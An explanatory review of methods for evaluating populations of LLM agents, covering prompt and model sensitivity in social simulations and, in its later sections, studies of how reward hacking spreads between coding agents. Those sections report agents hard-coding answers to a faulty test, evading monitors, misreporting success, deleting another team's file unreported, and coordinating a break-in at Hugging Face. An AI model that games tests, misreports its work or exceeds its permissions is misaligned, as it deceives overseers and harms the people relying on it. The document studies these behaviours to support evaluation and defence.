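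To learn how a factor affects the total, the evaluator has to change it for every agent, for example by hiding the length of the other queue from everyone, and rerun the whole simulation. Each complete run counts as one observation. Testing one agent's reason with 200 reruns takes 200 LLM calls, while 200 reruns of the whole crowd take 4.2 million if each of the 2,100 people in the hall makes ten decisions.

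## Varying prompts and models when agents have no fixed rules

Edeling and colleagues could vary CovidSim's inputs within plausible ranges because those inputs are numbers. An LLM agent has numerical inputs too, such as the queue length in its prompt, but its behaviour also depends on the wording of the prompt, the layout of the character description, how the program stores memories, and the LLM's version and sampling settings. The analogy with individual-based models fails here because nothing lies halfway between two wordings, and nobody can list all the equally reasonable ones.

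Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, in *Too human to model*, illustrate the problem with a thought experiment about the Bass model, which describes how a new product spreads. The share of the population that adopts the product at time $t$ is

$$f(t) = [p + qF(t)]\,[1 - F(t)]$$

where $F(t)$ is the share that already has it, $p$ is the influence of advertising and $q$ is the influence of other adopters. A modeller who raises $q$ gets a steeper curve and knows why. Zeng and colleagues then imagine 100 LLM agents in place of the formula. Among them are Novy, who loves new technology, and Stony, who distrusts it, and the agents discuss the product once a year. If the product spreads too fast, there is no $q$ to lower. The modeller has to rewrite the characters, the memory system or the instructions, and can only guess what each change will do. A rule that agents must buy the product after six advertisements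 would restore control, but it would also make the conversations pointless.

A modeller can still change one phrase in a prompt, rerun the simulation and measure the difference, so Zeng and colleagues go too far when they conclude that systematic experiments become almost impossible.

### One epidemic, five changes

In 2023 Ross Williams and colleagues built an early epidemic simulation with LLM agents. Each day, ChatGPT decides whether each resident of the fictional town of Dewberry Hollow stays at home. Residents meet five others if they go out and nobody if they stay in. The prompt gives the resident's name, age, personality, job and any symptoms, and can also include the share of the town that caught the virus the day before. Many residents stayed in when they were ill. When the prompt included the town's infection share, many also stayed in when infections were high, which flattened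 the epidemic and produced several waves.

Nobody had programmed the waves, but it was unclear how much they depended on the prompt's wording. In *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*, Williams and Hosseinichimeh (2026) changed one thing at a time and ran each version five times with 100 residents. They compared mobility, the share of residents who go out, at the same level of new infections. Their cost figures date from June 2023, so the results probably describe a version of ChatGPT from that time.

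| Change | Difference in mobility |
| --- | --- |
| The resident "is aware of" the virus instead of "knows about" it | −1.5 points (not significant) |
| The resident "learns" about the virus instead of "knows" about it | −10 points |
| The resident works despite having enough savings, instead of working to earn a living | +9 points |
| All residents have women's names | 0 points (not significant) |
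| Half the residents are called Jose and half Maria | −2 points (not significant) |

The researchers had expected "learns" to make residents more cautious, because it suggests the virus is news to them. But a modeller could have typed either word without seeing it as an assumption about behaviour. They had also expected savings to keep people at home, but the opposite happened. The new sentence describes someone who goes to work without needing the money, so ChatGPT may just have had that person keep going to work.

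Mobility fell as infections rose in every version, so the claim that these agents stay in when cases rise held under all five changes, but no claim about how many stay in did. The statistics probably overstate the precision of these differences, because they treat each simulated day as a separate observation although days from the same run resemble each other. As Williams and Hosseinichimeh point out, testing one very close pair of synonyms also gives little evidence about other pairs.

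### The same decision from four LLMs

*Epidemic Modeling with Generative Agents* (2026), a dissertation that uses the same framework, treats the choice of LLM as a separate source of sensitivity. In *The Epi-LLM Framework*, Ferencz, Keeling and colleagues (2026) compared four LLMs and also had data from people who played a phone game at the American University of Iraq-Baghdad. In the game, a virtual virus spread between players who came near each other, and players could choose to quarantine. The researchers gave each agent health beliefs based on the players' survey answers. An agent earned 5 points for a day in quarantine and 10 or 15 for a day outside, depending on its group. It lost all its points if it died of the virus.

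Agents run by each of the four LLMs quarantined enough to lower the epidemic's peak. Those run by Llama 3 70B stayed in quarantine longest and had the fewest infections, while Nemotron 120B produced a higher peak. But the researchers ran each LLM only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

They measured how much chance matters by giving agents the same prompt ten times. If an agent answers "yes" in a share $p$ of the repeats, its self-agreement is

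$$C = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which is 1 if it always gives the same answer and 0.5 if it splits evenly. Llama agents mostly scored 1. Nemotron agents scored about 0.6, which means that they gave their more common answer only about 72% of the time. Ferencz and colleagues suggest that less consistent LLMs may represent people better, since people are unpredictable too. However, an agent that tosses a coin is also unpredictable, and the way its choices vary has nothing to do with its beliefs or circumstances.

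The comparison with people used a pseudo-$R^2$, which measures how well someone's beliefs and reward group predict how often they quarantine. It was 0.055 for the agents and 0.072 for the human players. These similar figures show only that both populations were hard to predict. The best predictor among the agents was how serious they believed infection would be. Each extra point on a six-point scale raised their odds of quarantining by about 39%. Among people, strong health beliefs also changed how much the cost of quarantine mattered, and the agents didn't reproduce this. To predict whether paying people to isolate would work, a government would need agents that reproduce this effect.

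Ferencz and colleagues also told agents that they lived in China, Iraq, Kenya or the United Kingdom. The number infected by the end ranged only from 436 to 447. A modeller can't assume that an LLM will give agents a country's habits when the prompt only names the country.

### A paragraph, a list or a table

Changing a word in a prompt usually changes the meaning at least slightly. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* reports an experiment meant to keep the meaning fixed and change only the layout. Two LLM agents played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector got 5 and the other player 0. Every agent's character description said that it was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff, and was written as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. The researchers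 ran each version 30 times.

With GPT-5.2, pairs of agents that received the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than pairs that received the paragraph. The size of the gap depended on the LLM:

| LLM | Largest gap in cooperation between layouts |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 77 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 36 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | About 1 point |

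Someone who had checked only DeepSeek would have concluded that layout doesn't matter. LLMs had also differed in Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' cooperation game.

The researchers call this a butterfly effect, in which small differences grow as agents interact. Interaction may add to the difference, but the layout was enough to produce a large one. Against an opponent programmed always to cooperate, agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than agents with the paragraph. This is the largest gap possible, because cooperating against this opponent earns 3 points and defecting earns 5. The agents with the paragraph must therefore have cooperated nearly every time, and those with the table almost never.

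Other changes had much smaller effects. Presenting the history of the game differently usually changed cooperation by less than 10 points. In a second simulation, 100 agents with fixed opinions about regulating AI exchanged posts on a social network. Showing each agent ten posts at a time instead of five raised the share of interaction between like-minded agents from 54.2% to 56.8%. Changing how far back agents could remember had no significant effect.

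The researchers recommend matching the amount of testing to the claim. Even an exploratory result should not depend on one prompt, one random seed or one LLM. An explanation needs tests of the parts of the design that could produce the effect through a different mechanism, and policy advice needs the most testing. Since nobody can test every variation, they would start with the changes most likely to affect the claimed mechanism and try several versions of each. Claims about LLM agents in general also need tests with several families of LLM.

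They also propose an *audit card*, on which the modeller records the claim, the planned changes and what would count as the claim still holding. The card separates changes that represent a real difference in the world from those that don't. If an echo chamber forms only when like-minded people are already connected, that is a finding about where the claim holds, and the verdict is "scope-limited". If cooperation depends on whether the prompt uses bullet points, the result is a product of the implementation, and the verdict is "implementation-sensitive". The other two verdicts are "robust" and "inconclusive".

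A fire authority could apply this to a claim that one evacuation plan is faster than another. It could ask 15 people to write the agents' prompt independently from the same specification, then run both plans with each prompt. If the same plan is faster all 15 times, up to 18% of the prompts that such people would write could still reverse the ranking, at 95% confidence. The authority would then have a population of wordings to sample from, even though wording has no natural range. The result applies only to the LLM tested, so the authority would have to repeat the test with each of the others.

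### What 12,278 agents are worth

When Williams and Hosseinichimeh replaced "knows" with "learns", they changed every resident's prompt, so adding more residents wouldn't have averaged out the effect. Agents that run on the same LLM and prompt misrepresent people in some of the same ways, and therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent agents would.

If the errors of $N$ agents each have variance $\sigma^2$, and any two of them have correlation $r$, the variance of the average error is

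$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,[1 + (N-1)r]$$

With independent errors it would be $\sigma^2/N$. The *effective number* of agents is the number of independent ones that would give an equally accurate average:

$$N_{eff} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)r}$$

The stadium simulation WhatIf has 12,278 agents, and one LLM makes all their decisions. If $r$ were 0.05, these agents would be equivalent to about 20 independent ones. At the same $r$, 100 agents would be equivalent to about 17, and no number of agents could be equivalent to more than $1/r$, which is 20.

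The value of 0.05 is an assumption. An evaluator can't estimate $r$ from a single simulation, because an error that every agent makes doesn't appear as a difference between them. Estimating it takes data on people, or at least a comparison of several LLMs and wordings. Dividing the crowd equally among four LLMs would raise the effective number to about 80 if the errors of different LLMs were unrelated. The gain would probably be smaller, since LLMs learn from much the same text. When the agents are themselves under test, the evaluator wants to measure their shared tendency, so it doesn't count as an error.

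In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) used a simulation to compare private and shared mistakes. Simulated households read an economic signal and decided how much to spend, using a formula fitted to DeepSeek's decisions. When each household misread the signal in its own way, the error in average spending shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of households. When everyone in a community misread it the same way, adding households to each community didn't reduce the error, but adding communities did.

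### Measuring a response function

The case against LLM agents so far is that their behaviour changes with details no modeller can list, but there is a good argument that a modeller doesn't need to list them all. Once the LLM, the wording and the sampling settings are fixed, the agent chooses each action with a stable frequency in each situation. An evaluator can measure those frequencies and fit a formula to them. The formula estimates the response function and gives the modeller named parameters again.

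Itkin did this for Dewberry Hollow. Using Williams and colleagues' prompt, Itkin collected 462 decisions from DeepSeek and fitted the probability that a resident stays at home. In general form, the function is

$$P(\text{home}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bs + cx - dx^2)}}$$

where $s$ represents symptoms and $x$ the level of new infections in the town. The positive values of $b$ and $c$ mean that residents stay in more when they are ill and when infections rise. The last term makes the response level off as infections climb. Williams and colleagues had found the same signs with ChatGPT, but DeepSeek's response levelled off more strongly ($d$ was 1.77, against 0.65).

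Itkin then simulated an epidemic with the formula alone, without the LLM. Its peak was a seventh as high as in an epidemic where nobody reacted to infections, and it lasted about twice as long. A very contagious virus produced one wave, and a less contagious one produced several. Williams and colleagues had reported the same patterns with their LLM agents.

One run of the original simulation, with 100 residents for 50 days, takes up to 5,000 LLM decisions. In 2023, a run cost about $2 and could take over two hours. The formula needed less than a tenth as many decisions, and each later run costs almost nothing. A modeller can now vary $d$ from 0.65 to 1.77 and see whether the waves persist, as in ordinary sensitivity analysis. If data on people are available, the modeller can also compare each parameter with its human value.

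Many rules that keep people at home when infections rise would flatten the peak, so the match with the original patterns is weaker evidence than it may seem. But the match suggests that the residents' written reasoning wasn't needed to produce these patterns.

Itkin recommends checking for uninformative patterns before fitting anything. EconAgent, a simulated economy with LLM households, had reproduced Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall when unemployment rises, with a correlation of −0.918. Itkin made the households decide at random whether to work and got −0.998. Output in this model depends almost entirely on how many households work, so the pattern can't be used to infer how the LLM decides.

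### When the fitted function stops holding

A fitted function describes one LLM with one prompt. Itkin also used households fitted to DeepSeek's answers to test EconAgent's Phillips curve, the tendency of inflation to fall when unemployment rises. Asking DeepSeek to reason before answering moved the correlation between inflation and unemployment from −0.43 to −0.73. With a similar reasoning prompt, one DeepSeek model gave −0.67 and related models gave −0.78 and −0.84. An evaluator should therefore refit the function whenever the LLM or the prompt changes, including when a company updates an LLM without renaming it.

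Dewberry Hollow is also an unusually easy case because every resident reads the same figure in the newspaper. If residents reacted to illness among their own friends, a single formula for the average resident would not be enough, and the simulation would have to represent who knows whom. The same problem arises in WhatIf, where families discuss where to go.

An agent's behaviour can also depend on its memory. Itkin gave DeepSeek agents a history of conversations and measured how each one affected their attitudes. The earlier conversations together had 47% as much influence as the latest one. A function that includes only the current situation would miss this influence, just as it would miss the collective bias in Ashery and colleagues' naming game.

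Even private mistakes can leave a lasting error if the response is curved. Suppose no residents stay at home when there are no infections, 60% do when 2% of the town is newly infected, and 80% do when 4% is. If everyone reads the correct figure of 2%, 60% stay at home. If half of them misread it as 0% and half as 4%, the average reading is still correct, but only 40% stay at home. Households' decisions about whether to work followed a curve like this in Itkin's economy, and the error was no smaller with 3,200 households than with 100.

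Finally, a formula can go wrong where the data are thin. The curve that Williams and Hosseinichimeh fitted to mobility falls to 4% of residents going out when about 7% of the town is newly infected, then rises to 45% when 12% is. Any curve of this shape has to turn upwards somewhere, so the rise may be an artefact of the formula, although people might conceivably give up on caution as an epidemic gets worse. This can be checked by sending the LLM the prompt with 12% in it and counting the answers.

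### Messages whose effect should be known

Before any fitting, an evaluator can run a test that takes less work: give agents messages that should have an obvious effect and check that their responses rank in the expected order. *Calibrating the Instrument* (Degli Esposti, 2026) calls this property *controllability*. The study used 120 agents in a fictional Italian town. Each had a hidden trust score between 1 and 10, and the LLM saw only a life story written to fit that score. The agents' stated trust in the town's management of the water network correlated with the hidden scores at 0.89, so the stories had conveyed the intended attitudes.

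Each agent then received a message from the town, reacted to it over a simulated day and rated its trust again. Each test started afresh, and one message was a placebo about a neighbourhood festival.

| Message | Average change in trust |
| --- | --- |
| The town will replace all the pipes within 60 days and publish water tests weekly | +0.16 |
| The same message, in a separate test | +0.15 |
| Routine monitoring of the pipes has begun | +0.11 |
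| No message | −0.04 |
| There will be a festival on Saturday | −0.07 |
| The town is evaluating possible improvements but has no timetable | −0.51 |
| Supplies will be interrupted for three months and there is no money for repairs | −1.65 |

The figures come from runs at a low *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly an LLM draws its tokens. Higher temperatures gave a similar order.

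Degli Esposti wrote the message about evaluations to be weakly positive, but it lowered trust. Rereading it showed that it contained no promises or dates. The message about monitoring replaced it. The test was useful here because a modeller who skipped it might have reported that good news damages trust.

The study reports that the agents passed all seven criteria set in advance, but they passed the ranking criterion only after Degli Esposti moved the failed message lower in the expected order. With the original six messages, the rank correlation was 0.60, which was not statistically significant. The replacement message is a fairer test because it was supposed to raise trust. It raised trust by 0.15 points more than no message did, but such a comparison varies by about 0.13 points by chance. The agents clearly responded to bad news, but the evidence that they responded to mildly good news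 is weak.

An evacuation modeller could use the same design. An order to leave by exit 2 should increase the use of that exit, a suggestion should increase it less, and an announcement about next week's concert shouldn't affect it. Degli Esposti stresses that such tests show only whether agents respond as their designer intended. Agents could pass all of them and still trust official announcements far more than people do.

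### Letting an LLM write the rules

Another option is to use the LLM before the simulation starts instead of during it. In *Beyond Black-Box Agents* (Tang and Törnberg, 2026), the LLM reads a description of the problem and proposes variables and decision rules. The researcher edits or rejects them, and the simulation then runs as ordinary code.

Their first test was Schelling's model of segregation. The LLM proposed that an agent should calculate a score,

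$$\text{score} = \alpha \times \text{share of similar neighbours} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{share of empty cells nearby}$$

and move if the score is below its preference for living among similar people. The preference is a number from 0 to 1, so Tang and Törnberg could vary it over its whole range. Segregation was highest when it was between 0.5 and 0.6. It was lowest below 0.1, where few agents moved, and above 0.7, where dissatisfied agents kept moving and never settled.

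Because the rule is explicit, a reader can also dispute it. The LLM included empty cells to represent available places to move to, yet in this formula more empty cells make an agent less likely to move. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and a preference of 0.3, an agent with no similar neighbours stays if 70% of the cells around it are empty. Perhaps people do like having space around them, but the modeller should make that assumption deliberately. If LLM agents had behaved this way during a simulation, someone would have had to discover it by experiment.

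Schelling's model is famous, so the LLM may have reproduced it from its training data. Tang and Törnberg therefore tried a less standard problem, in which people stop expressing opinions that seem unpopular. Under the resulting rules, about 80% of the simulated minority fell silent, and showing minority opinions more often closed the gap with the majority. The result is plausible, but they didn't compare it with data on real people.

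Rules written by an LLM are hypotheses about human behaviour, and they need the same evidence as rules written by a person. They may not match what the LLM would do as an agent, since describing a decision and making one are different tasks. A modeller can check by running the rules and the LLM on the same situations. If the study is testing LLM agents, written rules can help to explain their behaviour but can't replace them in the simulation.

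## Evaluating populations in which the LLM agents are themselves the risk

If a prompt's layout changes how often LLM agents cooperate, that is a fault when the agents are meant to simulate people. A company that plans to deploy the agents should instead treat the effect as part of how its product behaves, and test the layout it will use. Agents tested for deployment don't have to behave like people, but the results can mislead if the tasks, models, network or incentives differ from those in deployment.

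### One cheat in a shared record

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether coding agents learn to cheat from one another. *Reward hacking* means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with a set of visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent might cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test's input and returned the wrong answer it expected.

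In most of the 17 experiments, agents could also see a record of their teammates' code. The record usually labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing the design, analysis and predictions before running them. They involved six commercial models and 20,111 agents, but that total counts an agent that worked for four rounds four times, and 16,129 of the 20,111 ran on gpt-5.6-luna.

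When these agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw its six neighbours' latest code without labels. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

### Which figures are causal

Neither of these comparisons measures the effect of seeing a cheat, because whether an agent saw one depended on what other agents did. In the teams' first round, when the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of agents with honest records. Honest examples may have discouraged cheating, or these agents may have had problems that made cheating less likely. When a problem makes cheating more likely, more agents cheat and more agents see a cheat, even if none of them copies another.

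A made-up case shows how misleading this can be. Suppose half the networks work on a problem where 30% of agents cheat whatever their neighbours do, and the other half work on a problem where nobody cheats. With six neighbours each, 88% of agents in the first half have a cheating neighbour, and 30% of those agents cheat. Across both halves, only 3% of agents without a cheating neighbour cheat. The gap looks like contagion even though no agent influenced another. Vaid's two network problems differed in this way, since none of the 3,055 agents on the second problem cheated.

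The causal evidence comes from experiments that controlled what each agent saw. They gave copies of the same agent the same problems and varied the planted record or message between conditions.

| Change | Model | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One accepted cheat in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| One accepted cheat in the record | gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
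| One accepted cheat in the record | gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |
| A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | gpt-5.6-luna | 96% | 68% |
| An honest agent's warning in the team chat, with the cheat unlabelled | gpt-5.6-luna | 64% | 21% |

One accepted cheat was therefore enough to cause more cheating, but it raised the rate for gpt-5.6-luna by 52 points, less than the 90 suggested by the live teams. Rejecting cheats gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Warnings worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. With a warning in the chat, 20% of agents cheated when the teammate's cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was labelled accepted.

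Vaid also controlled whether honest agents in the networks posted warnings. By the last round, 12% of agents were cheating in the networks with warnings, compared with 30% in those without. This comparison is causal too, but each figure comes from 764 agents in only four networks, so there are only four observations per condition.

### What has to match the deployment

The same study shows how much the result depends on details of the test.

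| Feature | Evidence that it matters |
| --- | --- |
| Task | Cheating reached 30% on one network problem and never occurred on the other |
| Model | With an accepted cheat in view, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases |
| Incentives | Of single agents told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Of team agents with an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 did |
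| What others' work shows | After seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none that saw an empty record |
| Memory | On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, against 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32% |

Whether gpt-5.6-luna "rarely cheats" depends on whether the sentence about acceptance is included, and a company could easily include it without thinking of it as an incentive.

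All the problems had a faulty test, so the percentages describe what agents do when honest work can't pass. To estimate how often its own agents will cheat, a company would also need to know how often they face such a task. It should test them with its real instructions and let them read as much of each other's work as they will in use.

### Conventions that single agents don't prefer

An evaluator can recognise cheating in one agent's work, but in the naming game that Ashery and colleagues ran, the bias appeared only after agents had interacted. The bias then reinforced itself, because agents that had come to favour the name M made it the more successful choice for the agents they met.

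The researchers also tested how easily a few agents could overturn the name a population had settled on, by adding some that always used the other one. The necessary share is 10% to 40% of the population in theoretical models, and it was 25% in an experiment with people. Among LLM agents it ranged from 2%, a single agent in a population of 48, to 67%, depending on the LLM and on which name the population had settled on. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker name even when no such agents were added. A company that tested only whether its agents reach agreement would not learn how easily an attacker could change what they agree on.

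In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) predicted the behaviour of such populations from that of individual agents. With two words to choose from and a memory of five encounters, an agent can have 1,365 different memories. The researchers recorded the LLM's probability of choosing each word for each memory, then simulated populations by drawing from those probabilities. The results closely matched populations run with the LLM itself. Inspecting individuals was enough here because it covered every situation that interaction could create.

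A single Llama agent with an empty memory preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". Outcomes also became more predictable as populations grew. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63% in the smallest population shown to 100% in the largest. The size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the LLM and the words. An outcome that looks like chance in a small test can therefore occur every time in a large deployment.

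*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) suggests the same for opinions. In populations of 20 to 500 agents, the majority's influence on each agent stayed about the same or grew with population size, while the agents' own bias tended to weaken. Larger groups were therefore probably at least as susceptible to collective misalignment as smaller ones.

Some critics think LLM agents may produce such conventions because they have read about similar experiments. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers this objection. The objection would be serious if the agents stood in for people, but it matters less to a company deploying them, which has to deal with the bias wherever it came from. The harder problem is that a coding agent's memory can hold almost any text, so nobody can list its possible states as Flint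 and colleagues did for their agents. An evaluator can only sample them, preferably from recorded runs of the population.

### From two rates to a population share

Suppose, for illustration, that the network figures were causal. An agent cheats with probability 0.02 if none of its neighbours cheated in the last round and 0.44 if at least one did. If a share $p$ of agents cheat and an agent's $k$ neighbours are independent, the chance that none of them cheats is $(1-p)^k$. The share that cheats in the next round is

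$$p_{next} = 0.02(1-p)^k + 0.44\,[1-(1-p)^k] = 0.44 - 0.42(1-p)^k$$

The share is steady when $p_{next} = p$. The last column repeats the calculation for agents that cheat only 0.2% of the time when they have no cheating neighbour.

| Neighbours | Steady share of cheats | Steady share if the unexposed rate is 0.2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 10% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 29% | 27% |
| 4 | 38% | 37% |
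| 6 | 42% | 42% |

The jump between two neighbours and three has the same cause as an epidemic threshold. While cheating is rare, each cheat leads to about $0.42k$ more in the next round, where $k$ is the number of neighbours. That is 0.84 with two neighbours, so chains of copying die out, and 1.26 with three, so they grow until most agents already have a cheating neighbour.

The equation treats every agent and task alike, leaves out warnings and anything agents remember from earlier rounds, and makes one cheating neighbour as influential as six. It also applies rates measured with six neighbours to agents that have fewer. The 2% may also be too low. In Vaid's networks, at most 6 of the 191 agents that weren't planted could see the planted cheat at first, yet 11% of agents cheated in the next round, so most of that cheating must have had another source.

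Independence is also doubtful where an agent's neighbours are also linked to each other. Cheats then bunch together and reach fewer new agents. Cheating reached 26% in Vaid's clustered networks and 34% in networks with reshuffled links, but the experiment was too small to establish a difference.

### Where the epidemic comparison helps

Epidemiologists distinguish exposure (here, whose work an agent reads), transmission (how much that work changes what the agent does) and the structure of the network. Each calls for a different remedy. A company can reduce exposure by hiding rejected submissions, reduce transmission by training agents to resist bad examples, or change the network by limiting how many agents share a record.

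Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, measured how unsafe behaviour spreads between agents in 20 scenarios. Depending on the model, agents took harmful actions in 0% to 5% of normal tasks and in 40% to 95% after exposure to another agent's unsafe work. In the simplest version of their account, the reproduction number is the number of agents that receive an affected agent's work before it recovers, multiplied by the chance that each one adopts the unsafe strategy. A benchmark can estimate only the chance of adoption, so the researchers say evaluators must estimate the reproduction number in the deployment itself.

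Honest work can also crowd out cheats. In Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, agents trained to cheat passed code to other agents as examples. Each receiving agent saw $k$ submissions that had passed the tests. While cheats are rare, their share among passing submissions is multiplied at each step by

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}$$

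where $\theta_1$ is the chance that an agent cheats after seeing one cheat among its examples, and $u_0$ is its chance of solving the task honestly without one. With five examples and a $\theta_1$ of 0.1, $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.56 if agents solve 90% of tasks and 1.67 if they solve 30%. The same agents could therefore be safe on easy work and spread cheating on hard work. In the experiments, cheating did persist or grow along some chains of agents on hard tasks, even after the agent that started it had left.

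### Where it breaks down

Agents can start cheating without being exposed to a cheater, so cheating doesn't always spread the way influenza does. Some of Vaid's agents cheated after seeing only honest teammates fail, and agents with the same model and instructions can also start cheating without any contact with each other.

Repeated exposure also adds less than it would for a virus. One accepted cheat raised cheating by gpt-5.6-terra from 17% to 58%. If each further cheat had the same independent chance of persuading an agent, three would have raised it to 89%. They raised it to 68%, perhaps because some agents would not cheat on some problems however many examples they saw.

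Agents also respond to the text around an example. Labels and warnings changed how many agents copied the same cheat. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studied ideas that spread between agents through ordinary messages and found that they failed to spread to agents with an explicit warning. The content can also change as it spreads. Along one of Hu and colleagues' chains, the comments justifying a cheat became more frequent and more persuasive.

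Exposure may result from an agent's behaviour as well as influence it. In 2026, OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An outside investigation cited by Wu, Ying and colleagues counted about 1,200 participants on the board and about 700 in the attack. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may have spread misbehaviour, gathered agents that were misbehaving anyway, or both.

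### What single-agent cheating rates predict

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it. Cheating rates range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

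These figures are useful for comparing models on the same tasks, and they suggest how often a cheat might start in a population. In the illustration, that starting rate matters a lot when agents have one or two neighbours. With two neighbours, cutting the rate among unexposed agents from 2% to 0.2% lowers the steady share from 10% to 1.5%. With four, the same cut lowers it only from 38% to 37%. Halving the rate among exposed agents, from 44% to 22%, would lower it from 38% to 7%, but a test of agents working alone can't measure that rate.

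An average over scenarios also hides where the cheating occurs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%. An agent could get about that score by cheating in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24, or by cheating occasionally in all of them. In the first case, if a company assigned hundreds of agents to that one kind of task, the average would be a poor guide to how often they cheated.

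The ranking of two models can even reverse when the test changes. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested single agents on cybersecurity tasks, GPT-5.5 tried to cheat in 11.4% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). When Hu and colleagues showed the same models a teammate's file that made failing tests appear to pass, Opus 4.7 cheated in 52% to 85% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. The tasks were very different, but a low cheating rate in single-agent tests doesn't guarantee that a model will resist bad examples.

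A single exposure may not be enough to test that resistance. When GPT-5.5 could revise its code after failing, it cheated in 14.5% of initially failed attempts when it saw three examples and in 24.9% when it saw ten. Evaluators should therefore let agents see test results and try again if deployed agents will do so.

Data from real use can help check the starting rate. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitors and of agents misrepresenting their success, each in about 2% of sessions. These rates don't measure how much of the behaviour came from other agents.

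### What reading transcripts adds

A program's score doesn't show whether the agent cheated to get it. In Vaid's first experiment, the software that flagged possible cheats was right only 78% of the time, and LLM readers who didn't know the experimental condition had to check its flags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built an LLM-based tool to search its own evaluation logs and found agents that had obtained existing solutions or gamed the grader. But in AISI's tests, neither asking the models nor reading their reasoning caught all the cheating.

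Logs of a population can also show which agents read whose work. In the team experiments, the shared record was a file that agents could open. If an agent cheated without opening it or receiving a message about it, the idea didn't come from the record. With these logs, an evaluator can estimate separately how often agents start cheating on their own and how often they cheat after exposure to the idea, which isn't possible from the total number of cheats alone.

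Many of Vaid's agents wrote that earlier acceptances suggested the approach was allowed, but the experiments that changed only the label are better evidence that acceptance mattered. An evaluator can apply the factor-change test to a deployed system by removing the teammate's cheat from the record and rerunning the agent. If the agent still cheats as often, removing cheats from the record is unlikely to help in that situation.
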